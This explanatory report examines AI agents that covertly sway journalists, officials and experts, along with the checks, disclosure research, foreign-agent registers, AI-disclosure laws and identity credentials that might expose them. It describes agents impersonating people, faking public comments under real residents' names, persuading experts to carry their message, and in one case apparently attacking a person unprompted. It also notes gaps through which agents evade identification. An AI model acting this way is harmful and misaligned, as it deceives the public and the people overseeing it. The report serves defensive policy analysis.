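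Officials elsewhere have found false senders by replying to their emails. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had also worked on that campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that appeared under their names. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general in March 2026 to investigate the South Coast comments.

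The district is considering a secure website for comments. This would make it harder to use a resident's name without permission, whether a person or a machine wrote the comment. It would not detect an agent that persuaded real residents to log in and object. It would also deter some people who have little time or don't want to create an account.

A regulator could also rely less on the emails it receives. Staff can check a claim that new heaters will cost too much without knowing who sent it. If 20,000 emails suggest that the public opposes a rule, the regulator could test this by surveying a random sample of residents. A survey takes time and money, but its result does not depend on who decided to write in or who prompted them. The proposed rules took nearly two years to develop, so there would have been time for a survey.

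### What disclosure does to advice

Journals and public offices often respond to hidden interests by asking people to declare them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is easy to require and lets the audience decide what to make of the information, but experiments suggest that audiences are not very good at this.

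*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with a guessing game. Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate estimates. Others advised them, and the advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, their advice became more biased. The estimators discounted this advice, but not enough to offset the bias.

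Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had warned their audience, while others may have exaggerated because they expected the audience to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that disclosure could backfire.

Research on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number someone has just seen, may help explain the audience's mistake. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the dissertation that includes the coin experiment, Cain describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The irrelevant sum strongly influenced their guesses. An adviser's number may influence people in the same way after the adviser discloses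 a bias, because they still have the number in mind even though they have learned not to trust it.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sah and her co-authors found that people felt pressure to follow an adviser who had admitted to a conflict of interest, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. The pressure could matter for an official who meets an expert in person, but much less for somebody reading a column at home.

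Other researchers have found that disclosure helps under certain conditions. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when audiences learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when audiences could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made dishonest advisers unrealistically easy to identify. In some, an adviser could exaggerate only by giving a number that everyone would later know to be impossible. A real doctor or economist usually has a plausible defence and may honestly believe the advice. The objection is a good one, although Cain was defending his own earlier work.

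In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

None of these experiments involved an AI adviser. An agent might not feel that a warning gives it permission to exaggerate, but if it were trying to change a decision and expected its audience to discount what it said, it would have the same reason to exaggerate as a person. A human audience would probably still discount too little. Most of the conditions that helped in the more favourable experiments would be missing, because an agent that loses its reputation can come back under a new name. Feedback and penalties are more likely to work if they apply to the expert who passes on the agent's message, because an expert can't do that.

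### Which checks still work, and who pays for them

The cases point to a fairly clear difference between testing the sender and testing the claim.

| Check | What it tests | Record so far | Against an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or video call | Sender | Wales avoided one at first; Goldiee took one | Weak, because synthetic speech can answer |
| Identity document | Sender | A forged licence got Kaharua a payment account | Weak against forgeries and no help with a persuaded expert |
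| AI-text detection and verification | Sender | Qwoted has banned hundreds; nobody knows how many it missed | Partial, because an expert can rewrite the text |
| Contacting named commenters | Sender | Five replies from 172 people | Finds stolen names but not persuaded residents |
| Declaring interests | Sender | Mixed results in experiments | Depends on what the intermediary knows and admits |
| Asking the people quoted | Claim | Exposed Goldiee; Ars did not contact Shambaugh and printed false quotations | Works as well as before |
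| Looking up places and records | Claim | Exposed Wales and Blanchard | Works as well as before |
| Peer review of a literature review | Claim | Let many of Wyeth's messages through | Weak if the agent also influenced the literature |

Checking a claim is more reliable than checking who sent it, because the facts don't depend on who wrote the email. Such checks can still miss a slanted selection of accurate findings. An editor can reduce this risk by asking a specialist who disagrees with the piece what it leaves out. Claims that only the sender can confirm, such as a memory or a private conversation, require trust in the sender.

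Testing claims also takes longer than screening senders. In *Pulling up the journalism drawbridge*, Mendel (2026) recalls getting 200 emails on some days as a reporter. If a basic check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take 33 hours, and checking only the two that look worth pursuing would take 20 minutes. It therefore makes sense to test claims late, once a reporter has decided a story is worth writing. Screening senders early is tempting because software can screen the whole inbox in seconds.

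Early screening can also shut out honest people whom journalists and editors don't know. Mendel, who now works in public relations for start-ups, describes a technology journalist who was letting an AI agent sort pitches and expected never to read one again. The journalist had already been ignoring emails from unfamiliar publicists and sending their calls to voicemail. After the Goldiee case, Hune-Brown couldn't bear to go through the pitches left in his inbox, although he thought some were probably from promising young writers. In a later conversation in The Local, Carmine Starnino, the editor of *The Walrus*, said his magazine was moving towards more seasoned writers. Hune-Brown would like two of every seven stories to come from new writers, but he no longer knows how an editor can learn to trust them.

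Screening by reputation could also make the problem worse. If reporters and officials read only messages from people they know, an AI agent has even more reason to win over one of those people, who can then get its message past the screening. Reporters and officials would also miss messages from strangers pointing out that an expert they know is wrong.

Editors could instead ask unknown writers for something that is easy to supply if the work is real, such as contact details for two of the people they interviewed. Somebody who invented the interviews would have to invent the people as well. Some interviewees need anonymity, so editors couldn't require this of every writer. But the request would let newcomers establish credibility without already being known, and it would have exposed Goldiee before the editors agreed to commission her.

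## Laws that require hidden backers and AI systems to identify themselves

An editor can ask a writer whose idea an article was but, unlike a government, has no way to punish a false answer. Some laws require people who work for a foreign state or a paying client to declare it on a public register. Others, mostly newer, require an AI system to identify itself to the people it deals with.

### Registers of people who act for somebody else

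The *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938* (FARA) requires a person to register with the US Justice Department if they act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, and carry out certain activities for it in the United States. These activities include lobbying officials, doing public relations work, and trying to influence any section of the public on US policy. Foreign principals include governments, political parties, companies and most individuals abroad. The law can apply even if the two sides have no contract, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*.

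Agents of a foreign principal have ten days to register. They must then label the material they distribute for the principal, and tell any official they lobby that they are registered. The law exempts people who do only genuine academic work, and American-owned news organisations that no foreign principal controls or funds.

Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a wilful failure to register carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and a labelling offence carries up to six months and a $5,000 fine. If the failure wasn't wilful, the government can only ask a court to order compliance, according to Skadden's *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities* (2025). Prosecutors don't have to prove which foreign principal was involved, which helps when a backer hides behind an invented investor, as happened at Tenet Media.

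Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025, is narrower. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) sets four conditions for its main tier:

1. A person makes an arrangement, formal or informal, with a foreign power.
2. The foreign power directs the person to do something.
3. The direction is to carry out political influence activities in the UK, personally or through someone else.
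4. No exemption applies.

A foreign power means a government, its agencies or its governing party. Companies don't count, even state-owned ones. A direction is an instruction the person is obliged to follow, though a request can qualify if it comes with a reward, such as travel expenses or academic honours. The scheme doesn't cover attempts to influence decisions that independent regulators normally make, or conversations that never lead to an agreement. People have 28 days to register, and offences carry up to two years in prison. A stricter tier, which covered Russia and Iran at launch, requires people to register nearly all activity directed by those states, with penalties of up to five years in prison.

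Lobbying registers cover paid work for domestic clients too. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 broadly defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays to contact officials more than once and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. Published articles don't count as contacts. An agent of a foreign company who registers under this act doesn't have to register under FARA, which requires more disclosure. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would require lobbyists to disclose when they use this exemption.

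### Enforcement in late 2026

On her first day as Attorney General in February 2025, Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She applied the same limit to Section 951, a separate law on people who act for foreign governments without notifying the Attorney General. King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) points out that the limit, read literally, may rule out charges for operations that put information into the United States rather than take it out. Placing a column through an expert would be such an operation.

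Prosecutors have not followed the limit consistently. They cited it when they dropped FARA-related charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar. But Caplin & Drysdale report that a jury convicted former congressman David Rivera in May 2026 over undisclosed lobbying for Venezuela's state oil company. In a Section 951 case in 2026, a website owner named Wang admitted to hiding that some of her site's content came from the Chinese government, according to Mondaq.

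On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded people of the penalties for acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes this as a possible sign of more enforcement after a quiet year. Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst* reports that a month later the department halted its case against a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in return for expensive gifts. An expert who takes a foreign state's money therefore faces a real risk of prosecution that is hard to predict.

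The rules may also loosen. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) describes a Justice Department plan, published in August, to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms rely on and to clarify how to label digital material. The department has not set a date.

Newer registers have produced few results so far. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) received no registrations in the first six months of a state register for agents of hostile countries and terrorist organisations. This could mean that Nebraska has no such agents or that they didn't register. Canada's register opened in August, and its commissioner told MPs that it was too early to judge compliance (Bronskill, 2026, *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows*).

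### Three experts

Suppose a foreign ministry pays an American professor to write columns about US policy, and uses an AI agent to send the instructions and drafts. The professor must register under FARA and label the columns, just as if ministry staff had sent the messages, because the agent is only the ministry's way of communicating. The academic exemption does not apply, because the Justice Department's regulations deny it to anyone engaged in political activities. A professor doing the same in Britain would also have to register, unless each column made clear that a foreign state had directed it. If the foreign state directed the professor to write privately to a British minister, the professor would have to register in any case.

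If the ministry hides behind an invented foundation, the American professor has probably committed no crime, because someone who doesn't know about a foreign principal can't wilfully fail to declare it. British law also punishes people who should reasonably have known from the facts they had, so an expert who accepted a large fee from an untraceable foundation might have committed an offence.

Suppose a chemical company's agent poses as a doctoral student and persuades a toxicologist that a safety limit is too strict. If the company is American, FARA doesn't apply. If it is foreign, it counts as a foreign principal, and the word "request" in FARA could in theory cover a toxicologist who writes a column because the "student" suggested it. Courts have read the law more narrowly. Caplin & Drysdale's guide cites a case in which shared staff, shared premises and similar views were not enough to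 make one organisation the agent of another. No lobbying register applies to the toxicologist either, because he or she has no client and gets no pay. The company's own staff might have to register if they lobbied officials directly, but an email to a toxicologist is not contact with an official.

In the last case, an AI agent persuades an economist to argue for looser rules on AI agents, and no person chose the message or the target. FARA defines a "person" by listing individuals and various groups of individuals, so a court would have to read the definition very broadly to treat software as a principal. If the agent's operator lives abroad, the operator could be a foreign principal, but an operator who never chose the message has not requested anything. The British scheme and the lobbying registers would not apply, because there is no foreign power and no client.

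| Case | FARA | UK scheme | US lobbying register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowingly paid by a foreign state | Must register and label | Must register, unless the only activity is clearly labelled articles | Cannot replace FARA registration |
| Expert deceived by a company's agent | Almost certainly no duty on the expert | No duty, because a company is not a foreign power | No duty on an unpaid expert |
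| Expert persuaded by an AI acting for no one | No principal | No foreign power or arrangement | No client |

It makes more sense to require whoever builds or runs an AI agent to register, since they can know about its messages before any expert does. Lawmakers could also close the gap by requiring registration from anyone an AI has persuaded, but that would cover everybody who changed their mind after talking to a chatbot. Even the present law draws free-speech objections. *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case* (Setty, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge rejected the former CIA analyst's argument that criminal enforcement of FARA chills protected speech.

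### Rules that make the AI identify itself

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other duties, it requires makers of AI systems to mark AI-generated output so that software can recognise it, though amendments gave makers of systems already on sale a few extra months to meet this duty. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

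The article also requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule very probably covers an agent that emails a journalist in the EU, and it does not exempt private messages. But the duty falls on the provider who built the system, so a customer who tells an agent to sign its emails "Michael Chen" may defeat the provider's notice without breaking this part of the article. The rule also gives the journalist no right to learn whose aims the agent serves, and a label that says only that a message comes from an AI does little to make the message less persuasive.

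Article 50 requires much less once a person publishes the text as their own. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to produce text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A columnist who reads an agent's draft and publishes it unchanged would normally meet both conditions. The duty may not cover the columnist at all if they only received the text by email and never used the system.

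The Act doesn't define how careful the review must be. A site like Acutus, with its hasty reviews and no named editor, would have trouble claiming the exemption, but an established newspaper could easily claim it for the same text.

American laws are narrower. California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. An agent lobbying a reporter about a bill in the state legislature isn't trying to do either of these things. The law also applies only to bots on public-facing websites and apps, which probably excludes private email.

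Newer state laws mostly protect consumers. Maine requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot they might mistake for a human. Utah requires an AI system in a consumer transaction to identify itself as AI when a customer clearly asks. New York and California require notices from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text.

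| Rule | An agent's private email to a journalist | Text that a person then publishes as their own |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Probably covered, but only the fact that it is an AI | Exempt after human review, if somebody takes responsibility |
| California bot law | Not covered unless it concerns a sale or an election, and perhaps not even then | Not covered |
| Maine and Utah consumer laws | Not covered, unless the journalist is being treated as a customer | Not covered |
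| Companion-chatbot laws | Not covered | Not covered |
| California AI Transparency Act | Not covered, because it leaves out text | Not covered |

### Identifiers that lead back to an operator

A journalist who gets an email with no AI notice can't tell whether a human wrote it or an agent broke the rules. Some researchers want agents to carry identification that a recipient's software can check. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual running copies of an AI system their own identifiers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, would extend the standards behind "log in with" buttons, so that an agent could prove who had authorised it and for what. For email, such a scheme could work as follows:

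1. The operator proves their identity to an issuer, such as a bank, a model provider or a public registry.
2. The issuer signs a certificate that links the agent's public cryptographic key to an identifier and keeps a record of the operator.
3. The agent signs each email with the matching private key and attaches the certificate.
4. The recipient's mail program checks both signatures, checks that the issuer has not cancelled the certificate, and displays a notice that the sender is an AI agent with a known operator.
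5. If the agent causes harm, the recipient reports the identifier. The issuer can then cancel the certificate, or name the operator if a court orders it.

Email providers already do something similar for domains. The DKIM standard lets a recipient's server confirm that a message came from the domain it names. But it doesn't show who controls the domain, and the Movchan agency could buy domains with a good history.

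Operator identifiers would help most in the case that registers miss, where an agent acts without instructions. MJ Rathbun may have attacked Scott Shambaugh without being told to, but somebody started the agent and gave it a personality. An identifier would have let Shambaugh reach that person on the first day, and an operator who expected this might have read the agent's posts before it published them. If the issuer gave all of an operator's agents a common code, two experts who had each received an email could also compare identifiers and find that the same operator was behind both.

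The registered operator might still be a front. A public-relations firm could truthfully register as the operator while keeping its client secret, so the certificate would need a separate field for the client, with a penalty for false entries. Traceability also creates risks for people with good reasons to hide. A dissident who uses an agent to send documents to foreign reporters would have to trust that no issuer would leak the record or hand it to the dissident's government.

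### Credentials that prove a sender is a person

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a credential that would let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing their identity. The two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can link a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

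To get a credential, a person might visit an office with an identity document. The issuer checks that they don't already have one. Their phone then creates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one and sends the public one to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid credentials. When a newsroom's contact form later requires proof of a credential, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the sender's secret key matches a key on the list without revealing which one. The phone also produces a pseudonym that stays the same for that newsroom but differs everywhere else. The newsroom checks the proof and can block the pseudonym if its owner misbehaves.

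This design protects privacy better than showing a passport, but it hinders the shared archive of agents' emails described earlier. If one sender wrote to ten experts, each expert would see a different pseudonym, and the archive could not link the pseudonyms. Newsrooms could agree to count as a single service and all see the same pseudonym, but the sender would then lose some of the privacy that justified the system.

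Some people would be unable to get a credential. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a foreign issuer would not accept. Issuers could use biometrics instead, such as iris scans, but many people would refuse, and people cannot replace their irises if the scan data leaks. Reporters who accepted messages only from credential holders would also lose tips from frightened sources.

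People can also lend or sell their credentials, and somebody short of money might rent one out cheaply. If the price were $30, a campaign that needs 10,000 fake accounts on one platform would have to find 10,000 lenders and pay $300,000, which is a serious obstacle. An agent that writes to ten experts would need only one lender and $30. Expiry dates and repeated face checks would raise the cost, but limiting people to one credential each mainly stops campaigns that need many accounts, not those that try to win over a few trusted people.

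Agents can also stay outside both schemes. An operator with an open-weight model and a private server can send unsigned email that looks like unsigned email from a person. A missing credential is more suspicious when more honest people have one. In the newsroom that gets 1,000 pitches, 50 of them from concealed agents, if no agent has borrowed a credential and 20% of the human senders have one, 760 people and 50 agents lack credentials, so only about 6% of pitches without one come from agents. If 95% of the humans have credentials, the figure is 51%. The credential is therefore of little use to early adopters, and its absence becomes informative only when going without one is already a serious handicap.

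Honest operators also need a reason to identify their agents. If identified agents had their emails deleted unread, operators would have a reason to hide that their agents sent them. Newsrooms and public offices could set up a separate inbox for identified agents and read some of what arrives. This would come close to fulfilling the aim of the agents that wrote to Schneier, but it may be worth accepting in order to know who runs them.
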